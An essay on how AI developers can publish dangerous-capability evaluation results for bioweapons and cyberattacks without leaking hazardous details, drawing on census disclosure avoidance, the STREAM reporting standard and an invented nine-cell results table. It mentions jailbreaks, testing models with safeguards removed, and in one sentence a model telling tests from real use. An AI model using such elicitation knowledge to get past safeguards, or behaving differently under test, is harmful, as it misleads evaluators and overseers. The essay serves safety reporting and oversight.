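# Publishing the results of dangerous-capability evaluations without giving away hazardous details

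## What the evaluations are, and why publishing them is hard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and the results help them decide what safeguards it needs. They publish some of the results, usually in a model report (many developers say "system card" or "model card"). Governments, researchers and the public use these reports to check what a developer says about the dangers of its own product. But a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would also give some help to people trying to make one. Developers therefore have to decide how much to publish and in what form. Statistical agencies such as the US Census Bureau have worked on a closely related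 problem for decades.

### How evaluators test for dangerous capabilities

Developers decide in advance which levels of ability, called thresholds, would require stronger protections for a model. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model could reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. Testing the biological equivalent directly would mean making the weapon, so evaluators collect indirect evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the biological tests into three main methods: question sets, red-teaming and controlled studies. The same division fits cybersecurity reasonably well.

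A question set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Evaluators can usually run one automatically, so they can repeat it on every new model and compare the scores. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes its tests of an OpenAI model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The model scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions for which the human expert baseline is 21.6%. Some benchmarks give the model a long piece of work to finish. SecureBio, for example, had the model rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them. A high score shows that a model knows things or can do things on a computer, but not whether a person using the model could complete the laboratory work.

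In red-teaming, experts play the attacker. They work with the model over many exchanges, adapting their approach as they go, and then judge how much it helped. Anthropic describes such an exercise in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in chemical and biological defence developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. With panels this small, one person's rating can change the result substantially, and a reader who saw only an average would not know that the chemists had disagreed.

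Some exercises give teams a limited time to complete a task. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for one of these, run on the later model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model. The same graders gave low scores for feasibility, and no report has yet received more than 3 out of 10. A developer could alarm readers by publishing only the time estimate, or reassure them by publishing only the feasibility scores.

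Controlled studies come closest to measuring what matters for misuse, which is how much the model helps a person. Researchers typically divide participants at random into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as web search, and set both the same task. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the control group in a virology trial scored 0.27 on average and the best-performing group with the model scored 0.68, an uplift of 0.41. Participants with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, so their work was much better but still not sound. These trials take a lot of effort, and Anthropic omits them for some models that do not advance on earlier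 ones.

All of these methods depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools or further training that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the elicitation was inadequate. Refusals are the most obvious difficulty. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may understate what the model can do. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in its red-teaming, its uplift trials and some of its automated tests, so it took several results from an earlier version of the model without those safeguards. SecureBio left refused answers out of its virology scores, so the 61% covers only the questions that the model answered. An ordinary user, who meets the safeguards, would get less help than that figure suggests.

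### Who runs the tests, and where the results appear

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card in-house and used outside evaluators for others. Outside testers usually work to the developer's timetable. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio found that an early version, with one layer of protection switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests on a test of evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and OpenAI had time to supply a version that refused all of them.

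Government bodies also test models, including the British and American AI safety and security institutes. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public documents on biological evaluations, which may not be complete, has 18 entries from 2023 and 2024. Developers, academics, a think tank and the two institutes wrote them. They range from research papers on a single test to model reports that may mention a test without describing it in detail.

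Developers now usually publish results in model reports. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, with separate sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Anthropic issues a system card with each release and, less often, a longer risk report that covers all its models. It published its August *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages redacted. SecureBio published a short summary for general readers alongside a full technical report. The same finding may therefore reach the public in two or three versions that differ in detail.

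### Two aims that conflict

Outsiders have to be able to check a safety claim. For instance, Anthropic, which sells access to Claude Mythos 5.1, concluded that the model cannot yet replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic may well be right, but a reader who has only the conclusion cannot tell whether the testing was careful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what model reports should contain, argues that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. It also cites companies in other industries that misused safety evidence outsiders could not properly examine, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

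But an attacker must not learn from the report how or where the model helps. One danger is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as the prompts that got the best results out of a model. A report can also create an attention hazard by pointing people towards a dangerous possibility they had not considered, even if it gives no details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* weighs these hazards against the benefits of openness, which include public trust and the chance for other researchers to repeat and compare studies.

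The aims conflict because much of the detail that helps a reviewer also helps an attacker. A sample task lets a reviewer judge whether the test measures anything relevant, but it also shows an attacker which problems the evaluators think matter. A description of the elicitation lets a reviewer judge whether the testers tried hard enough, but it may also serve as instructions for an attacker. The Forum's experts did not agree on whether developers should publish their elicitation methods.

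The conflict also grows as models improve. A developer whose model fails every test reveals little hazardous information by publishing the results. The Forum suggests that once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall level of risk. Readers would then get the least evidence about the models that most need outside scrutiny. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details, since a detailed report can reveal their methods to competitors. Readers cannot tell from an omission alone whether the developer was protecting the public or its own interests.

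### The same problem at a statistical agency

Statistical agencies must publish useful figures about people and firms without exposing any one of them. In the United States, both duties are law. Section 9 of *Title 13* of the U.S. Code, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids any publication that would let a reader identify the data a particular person or business supplied. Staff who disclose protected information can go to prison for up to five years. Section 131 of the same title (as reproduced on omb.report) orders the government to "take, compile, and publish" censuses of manufacturing and other businesses every five years. In a paper on its own practice, the Census Bureau (2005) says that it must protect what people tell it and that it also has a responsibility to release data for statistical analysis.

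Removing names is not always enough to protect a firm's information. If a county has only one cement works, a table of cement output by county reveals that firm's output without naming it. In *Protecting The Statistics*, Abowd (2018), then the Bureau's chief scientist, described the legal duty as never revealing such information "even indirectly". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, the Bureau calls the methods that prevent this "disclosure avoidance", and a Disclosure Review Board is mainly responsible for checking that each product meets the legal standard before release.

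Agencies have four broad methods:

- Suppression means leaving chosen figures out of a published table; when an editor does the same to text, the usual word is redaction.
- Coarsening means publishing less detail, and PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, an online guide from a population research organisation, gives rounding, merging small areas into larger ones and printing ranges in place of exact counts as examples.
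- Noise infusion means changing figures by random amounts before publication, a practice that the US Department of Commerce banned from its statistics in June 2026.
- Tiered access means giving different readers different amounts of detail, according to need and trust; Title 13 itself lets only sworn officers and employees examine individual census returns.

A census is only a partial analogy for an AI evaluation. A census office wants to publish totals and hide the individual records behind them, and a national total seldom reveals anything about one household. In an evaluation, the dangerous fact may itself be a finding, possibly the most important one in the report.

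### An invented result

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a developer tests a model on 180 tasks covering three domains of harmful activity, labelled A, B and C, and three successive stages of a project within each domain. That gives nine cells of 20 tasks each. Real evaluators often organise their tests in a similar way, and the Frontier Model Forum's scheme for biology has six such stages. Human experts attempt the same tasks and solve 10 of the 20 in every cell. The model's results are as follows.

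| Tasks the model solved | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| Domain B | 12 | 6 | 17 | 35 |
| Domain C | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 34 | 20 | 24 | 78 |

The developer would like to tell the public that the model performs below expert level. This is true of the whole test, on which the model solved 78 of 180 tasks (43%) and the experts solved 90 (50%). But in domain B at stage 3, the model solved 17 of 20 tasks and the experts solved 10. The model solved 7 of the 40 stage 3 tasks in the other two domains.

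The 17 is the sensitive figure because an attacker who saw the full table would know which project to choose and at which stage to ask the model for help. If the figure had been a 4, the developer could have published the table unchanged. A government official checking whether "below expert level" is a fair summary needs the 17 just as much, because it is the strongest evidence against that claim and the totals give only a weak hint of it. The total for domain B is 35 of 60, a little above the experts' 30, and the total for stage 3 is 24 of 60, below the experts' score.

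## What an evaluation report can give away

The usual definition of an information hazard comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition covers the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, but also the result of a match that someone has recorded to watch later, so it is too broad for a developer deciding what to leave out of a model report.

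Bostrom also sorts hazards by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea from which a capable person can work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. His list also includes attention hazards, which can arise even when the possibility is already in print. An attention hazard is therefore strictly a kind of information hazard, but people who write about AI evaluations usually treat the two as separate and use "information hazard" only for the content itself.

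Directing an attacker's attention matters because the attacker has to search for where the model is strongest. In the invented evaluation with nine cells, that is domain B at stage 3. If an attacker tries the cells in random order and would recognise the strong one on reaching it, the search takes five tries on average with no information, two if the attacker knows that the strength lies in domain B, and one with the full table. The table saves these tries without explaining how to do anything harmful. The value of the saving depends on how much work each try takes, which could be an afternoon of questions to a chatbot or months in a laboratory.

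*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of warnings that drew attention to biological weapons without containing a method. When Western powers publicly renounced these weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

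In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) give a narrower definition that covers information someone could use, with little or no modification, to cause serious and widespread harm. They wrote it for biosecurity research at RAND, an American policy institute, but it suggests a workable test for evaluation results. A detail is hazardous if it would let a person who wants to cause severe harm do something they could not do before, or do it much sooner or more cheaply. The downside of withholding a detail is whatever defenders or legislators can no longer do without it.

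### Five kinds of leak

The most obvious way a report can leak hazardous details is by including the test's questions and the model's answers. The answers are often more dangerous, because a correct answer solves a problem that the question only poses. McCaslin and colleagues say developers should keep certain details out of public reports, for example detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. Full transcripts expose more of this information than a single sample question does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends transcripts for outside evaluators who need to spot faulty methods, but warns that they might contain hazardous information.

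Elicitation methods are a second source of danger. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Publishing such a technique gives the same gain to anyone able to apply it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. It is not always easy to tell which details are sensitive. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting, an invented developer explains that its model's best run came from a prompt with a more academic framing, a detail that both a reviewer and an attacker would want to know.

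A report can also expose weaknesses in a model's safeguards, for example by describing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Unlike facts about a virus, though, these weaknesses are limited to one model or a few, and the developer can often fix them.

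Scores broken down by task can show an attacker where the model helps most, as the 17 out of 20 in the invented table does. A finding that a model is poor at planning but good at troubleshooting leaks the same kind of information, since an attacker can use it to decide which part of the work to give the model and which part to do some other way.

Finally, an attacker can use a comparison of several models to choose which one to use. This risk arises mainly for outside evaluators and academics, because a developer's own model report has to name its model.

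An editor can cut test items, elicitation methods and safeguard weaknesses from a report and still keep the scores. The map and the comparison are harder to cut because they are results themselves, and often the ones readers most want.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers often give commercial and safety reasons together for withholding details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one company that promises to share results while minimising information hazards and taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". The review recommends that the company set more detailed redaction criteria in advance, to limit its discretion. The Frontier Model Forum also combines the two kinds of reasons when it recommends keeping the training data used to improve a model on biology tests private, citing misuse,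 proprietary concerns and attention hazards.

Another reason to withhold test questions is contamination. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well without having the ability being tested. The AAIMES Network suggests keeping some questions private so that evaluators can compare a model's scores on the published and unpublished parts. It adds that a small reserve may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

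Companies also have reasons they are less likely to state. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on their openness, found that the companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. It points out that capability results help sell a model, while a report of its risks could increase the company's liability and invite lawsuits. A related motive is to avoid what Bostrom calls an "embarrassment hazard", which includes damage to a firm's reputation.

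These reasons differ in what they can justify.

| Reason for secrecy | Who would gain from publication | What it can justify withholding | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attackers | Any detail that helps them, sometimes including a score | When the developer fixes the weakness or the knowledge becomes common |
| Commercial confidentiality | Competitors | Training data, private tools, some elicitation methods | When competitors catch up |
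| Contamination | Nobody in particular, but later scores lose their meaning | Questions and answers | When evaluators retire the test |
| Liability or embarrassment | Customers, courts, critics | Nothing that bears on public safety | Does not apply |

Contamination doesn't justify withholding a score, and commercial confidentiality rarely does, since companies advertise their scores on other tests. If a developer runs a test but leaves the score out of its model report, the risk of misuse is usually the only good reason, and the developer should be able to say so. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws a comparison with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

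Navaie also warns that an exception for information hazards could become a pretext for selective openness. He would require anyone who imposes a restriction to write down five things: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether a milder measure would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when to review the decision. A restriction should not go ahead if any of these is missing. A purely commercial restriction would probably fail on the first item.

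### Some hard cases

An attacker who reads only that a model has crossed a threshold learns that the model is worth trying, which is an attention hazard, but not in which domain or at which step. In the invented evaluation, the attacker could not rule out any of the nine cells. Legislators would lose a great deal without the statement, because they learn from it that the developer's own rules now call for stronger protections. Withholding it might not keep the crossing secret, since users may notice the new protections. The case for publishing this much seems strong, except perhaps when the threshold is so specific that its name reveals the method.

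An attacker learns little from a null result, but outsiders need its details more than those of a success, because a low score can come from weak elicitation rather than a lack of ability. Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted argue for more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. But if a developer always describes failures in full and then says nothing about one domain, readers can guess that the model succeeded there. Bostrom makes the general point that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

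Publishing a model's score on a public question set saves an attacker only some time and a little money, because anyone who has the questions and access to the model can repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting such results in full. Withholding them would deprive defenders of the easiest way to compare models. The argument for publishing is weaker when the developer tested a version that outsiders cannot get, such as one without safeguards. An attacker could not have measured that score directly, and can learn from it how much there is to gain by breaking the public version's safeguards.

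A detailed threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and where they would need help. A complete one is close to being a plan, and would be dangerous even if no AI were involved. But without any threat model, nobody can judge whether a test measures something relevant. A general description keeps much of the value. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample that specifies a small group of novices with about $15,000 and no laboratory skills, and it names no particular agent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is more general still. It describes broad concerns that AI lets less skilled people use existing methods and lets skilled people do worse things than before. That is enough for a public debate, but not for a specialist to check whether a set of questions covers the steps that matter.

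*The name of a poorly guarded model* may be the most useful item on this list to an attacker, who can act on it the same day without any skill. But if nobody publishes the name, customers and regulators cannot pressure the developer, and outside security experts cannot help. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but would allow naming one that is already publicly available, because outside experts could then work on the problem. Telling the developer first and the public later resolves many of these cases. It does not help much with a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

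How long or technical a detail is tells readers little about how dangerous it is, because a name can do more harm than a page of statistics.

### The argument for withholding

The argument for withholding a particular detail has four premises:

1. The detail is new, in that it adds to what attackers already know.
2. They could use it.
3. They could not readily find it or work it out elsewhere.
4. It will reach someone who is able and willing to act on it.

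If all four hold, publication raises the risk of severe harm. Each of them is open to objection.

Much of what looks alarming in a transcript is already in textbooks. Lewis and colleagues would count information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. This is a good objection to withholding a model's answer to an undergraduate question, but a weaker one for attention hazards, where the harm comes from picking out a few facts among thousands, even if none of them is new.

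Someone who reads that a public model is strong at a certain step of a dangerous project can ask the model for the rest. This makes the objection that nobody learns a technique from a score weaker than it would be for an ordinary scientific paper. The objection still has some force, because such a project needs many pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues think the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous, and the hardest may be hands-on skill that no document conveys. The score would also be nearly useless to someone without access to the model, or if the model's safeguards held.

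The third premise depends on who the attackers are. A state with its own laboratories can run its own evaluations, so hiding a result from it achieves little. Lewis and colleagues conclude that when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, people can share easily discovered information widely, because those attackers probably have it or soon will. When attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them would never make even an easy discovery alone. AI developers worry about both groups, but much of their testing concerns novices, for whom the premise is more plausible.

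Few readers of model reports are terrorists, and fewer still could carry out a biological attack. Atanda and colleagues describe how Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory and began to grow the bacteria, but the large-scale release it planned never happened. The case shows that malicious people do read the technical literature, but also that the literature was not enough in this instance. In cybersecurity, hazardous details are more likely to reach someone who can act on them. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

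Even if all four premises hold, the developer should withhold the detail only if secrecy will prevent more harm than it causes, and this further premise may be the hardest to establish. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger had been smaller than the researchers thought, and secrecy had made the mistake harder to find. A developer that withholds an alarming evaluation result runs the same risk, since the test may have been faulty and outsiders cannot check it.

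Trying to keep findings secret too late can be worse than not trying at all. In 2011 a virologist described at a conference how his laboratory had made a lethal bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. A US government advisory board then recommended against publishing that work and a similar paper. Lewis and colleagues observe that public arguments like this advertise the hazard and reveal to bad actors which approaches experts fear most. They recommend making such decisions before the work begins, where possible. For AI evaluations, this would mean setting the publication rules before anyone has seen the scores, which would also make it harder for a developer to cite safety as a reason for withholding results only when they are embarrassing.

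Nobody can weigh these things precisely. Atanda and colleagues score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and combine them in a grid, but they warn that the lowest likelihood score can cover both a 0.01% and a 1% chance of the same catastrophe, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that information which would resolve the uncertainty is very valuable, and evaluation results often provide it.

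### The case for openness

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that openness about what models can do reduces risk overall. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests models for catastrophic risks. He supports sharing test tasks, results for particular systems, accounts of their strengths and weaknesses, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results.

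Christiano's main reason for favoring publication is that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on security. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume, for instance, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano expects governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He also thinks that published results mostly inform outsiders, since people who work with the models every day already have a good sense of what they can do. He guesses that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

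He weighs this against the harm of faster AI progress, since impressive results attract investment, but he thinks the harm is smaller than it looks. For improvements to AI agents, he guesses that speeding up progress by one day now slows it by about half a day later, because some of the easy gains have already been made. He also guesses that a day later on, when systems are powerful and researchers can study the real dangers, is worth at least twice as much as a day now, so the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. He estimates that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, and calls this a wild guess.

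Christiano's ratio does not account for misuse. He was writing mostly about AI systems escaping human control, a danger that does not grow much when a stranger reads a test result. His ratio is therefore little help in deciding whether to publish a working jailbreak or a laboratory protocol. It is more relevant to publishing the level and pattern of a model's abilities, because that knowledge changes what developers and governments do. A legislator may gain a lot from knowing that a model answered 17 out of 20 questions correctly, but nothing from seeing the prompt that produced those answers. Christiano would go further, and hoped that ARC Evals would eventually share transcripts more freely. He also expected the benefit to be largest over the following few years, while people were most likely to be taken by surprise.

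Older arguments also favor publication. Bostrom, whose paper is mostly about the harm that information can do, says that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to ignore it, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one, raising fears that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Some critics thought the paper should not have been published. According to Lewis and colleagues, other experts thought it had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

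Together, these arguments support openness about findings much more than openness about methods. But findings are sometimes hazardous too, so publishing them while withholding the methods is not always safe.

### Why a census office has an easier secret

To protect facts about individual respondents, a census office has to hide the part of a figure that depends on one record. In a county with a single cement works, the cement output figure would drop to zero without that firm. If the county had a thousand small firms, removing any one would hardly change the total, so the office could publish it safely.

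In the invented evaluation, the model solved 17 of 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3, or 85%. Removing any one task would leave the score between 84% and 89%. The sensitive information is the pattern across all 20 tasks rather than any single task, yet a census office would regard that kind of pattern as safe to publish. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result, so it would protect the individual tasks but still reveal the high score.

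A census office can hide how much cement one firm produced and still serve economists well, because they seldom need that figure. But an official checking a developer's safety claim wants the same figure as an attacker. People can also accept an omission more easily from a census office, which has no stake in whether cement output is high or low, than from a developer, which would usually prefer its model to look safe.

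Some parts of an evaluation resemble census records, and statistical agencies' methods apply to them with little change. Volunteers in an uplift trial have a right to privacy, and so may the experts on a small panel, where one unusual rating could identify the person who gave it. Test questions are separate items that evaluators can hide one at a time.

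## What a reader needs in order to believe a result

A developer that withholds part of its results needs readers to believe the rest. Three separate things determine whether they should: whether they can interpret a result, whether they can check it, and whether it is hard to fake. Readers can interpret a result if they know what the test measures and what counts as a high or low score. They can check it if they, or someone they trust, can repeat the test or examine the records. It is hard to fake if a dishonest developer could not easily have published the same result.

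In the invented evaluation, the model scored 85% in domain B at stage 3. Readers who also learn that human experts scored 50% can interpret the model's score but cannot check it, and a dishonest developer could have made up both numbers. Anyone can check a public model's score on a public question set by running the test again, even if the developer explained the score badly. Publishing only the convenient results is also a form of faking. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

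### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists in detail what readers need from a report on chemical and biological question sets. Its three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, to test whether different readers would reach similar scores. The authors clarified the wording in response.

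They had four goals. A report should earn credit only for information that helps a reader, developers should have little extra work, nobody should have to publish anything hazardous, and scoring should need little subjective judgement. They also wrote a sample answer for every item and found that many took only a few sentences.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Some apply only to human graders and others only to automatic ones, so no single test has to meet them all. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its stated minimum, and no points otherwise. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

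| Group | Criteria | What the report should give | What a reader could then rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would show an ability is present or absent, a sample question and answer | The test has little to do with the danger |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded, how far graders agreed | A faulty answer key or erratic grading produced the score |
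| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | The model scored low because it refused or because the testers did not try hard |
| Model performance | 3 | Average and best scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | The score was luck, or the developer picked a flattering run |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, qualifications and working conditions, or a reason for having none | A score that sounds low is really at expert level |
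| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, time for review, disagreements | The developer decided what counted as dangerous after seeing the scores |

A score may be strong evidence in only one direction. In one of the sample answers, an invented developer treats a score below 60% on an easy test as strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but treats a higher score as only minor evidence of that skill. The best run can matter more than the average, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Automatic graders have sometimes favoured models from their own family. If human experts are rushed or badly paid, their scores will be too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

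STREAM assesses how a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test itself. A report on a badly flawed test can earn full marks if it lets readers see the flaws. The standard therefore helps readers most with interpreting results. It also helps a fair amount with checking them, since many of its items are details another team would need to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later framework, would help more with checking by linking the written documentation to data from the test runs.

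STREAM does less to prevent faking, because a developer that invented its numbers could fill in every item. Two of its provisions make faking harder. To get full credit for stating what would have changed their conclusion, developers must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider. Developers that withhold sensitive details can get credit if they show those details to an independent body that publishes a statement about them.

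### What the number of questions adds

The number of questions is one of the simplest items in STREAM, and a reader who does not have it cannot work out how much a score might owe to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for how well the model would do on similar questions beyond those in the test. One common way to calculate it is the Wilson method. If the model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the two ends of the interval are:

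(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 tasks out of 20, *p* is 0.85 and *n* is 20, and the formula gives 0.794 plus or minus 0.154, or roughly 64% to 95%.

A reader who sees only "85%" can't calculate the confidence interval. The figure could come from 11 tasks out of 13, which gives an interval of 58% to 96%, or from 170 out of 200, which gives 79% to 89%. An official might reasonably order more testing in the first case and act at once in the second.

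The experts' 10 out of 20 has an interval of 30% to 70%, which slightly overlaps the model's. A calculation for the difference itself, which treats the two sets of results as independent, puts the model between about 6 and 57 percentage points ahead, so the overlap is not a reason to conclude that the model may be no better than the experts. The results are fairly good evidence that the model beats the experts, but they give a poor estimate of the margin.

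The Canadian AI Safety Institute's 2026 guidance for evaluators, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

An interval of this kind accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the test, not for weak elicitation or errors in the answer key. Running the same 20 tasks ten times would give a better estimate of how the model does on those tasks but would reveal little about how it would do on others, so a report should give both the number of tasks and the number of runs.

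The number of questions in a benchmark can be misleading if many of them no longer separate strong models from weak ones. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. If every current model solves the same 12 of 20 tasks, only the other 8 help a reader compare the models.

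### What developers have reported

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

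Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report for at least one test, another 8 were only partly satisfied, and 7 were not satisfied by any report, even in part. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The most criteria met for any one test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

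Two of the study's examples show how a missing detail can change what a result seems to mean. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

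The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report, but it could have warned that scores on the easier format might be near their ceiling.

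None of the three reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out the sample questions and elicitation details because of concerns about helping attackers, contamination, or commercial confidentiality. They also note that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to fixed rules about which results would change their conclusion. They think this can be justified, and ask only that developers give an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk, and say that developers could revise this set later.

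The study has limits. All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score some items differently. The reports came out before the standard, so the scores describe normal practice at the time, not a failure to follow agreed rules.

Nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of the 2026 reports. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to early June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the best grade, a C+, and four companies received an F. These grades reflect the quality of both testing and reporting, and each expert could weigh the evidence differently, so the grades cannot show whether reporting has improved since 2025.

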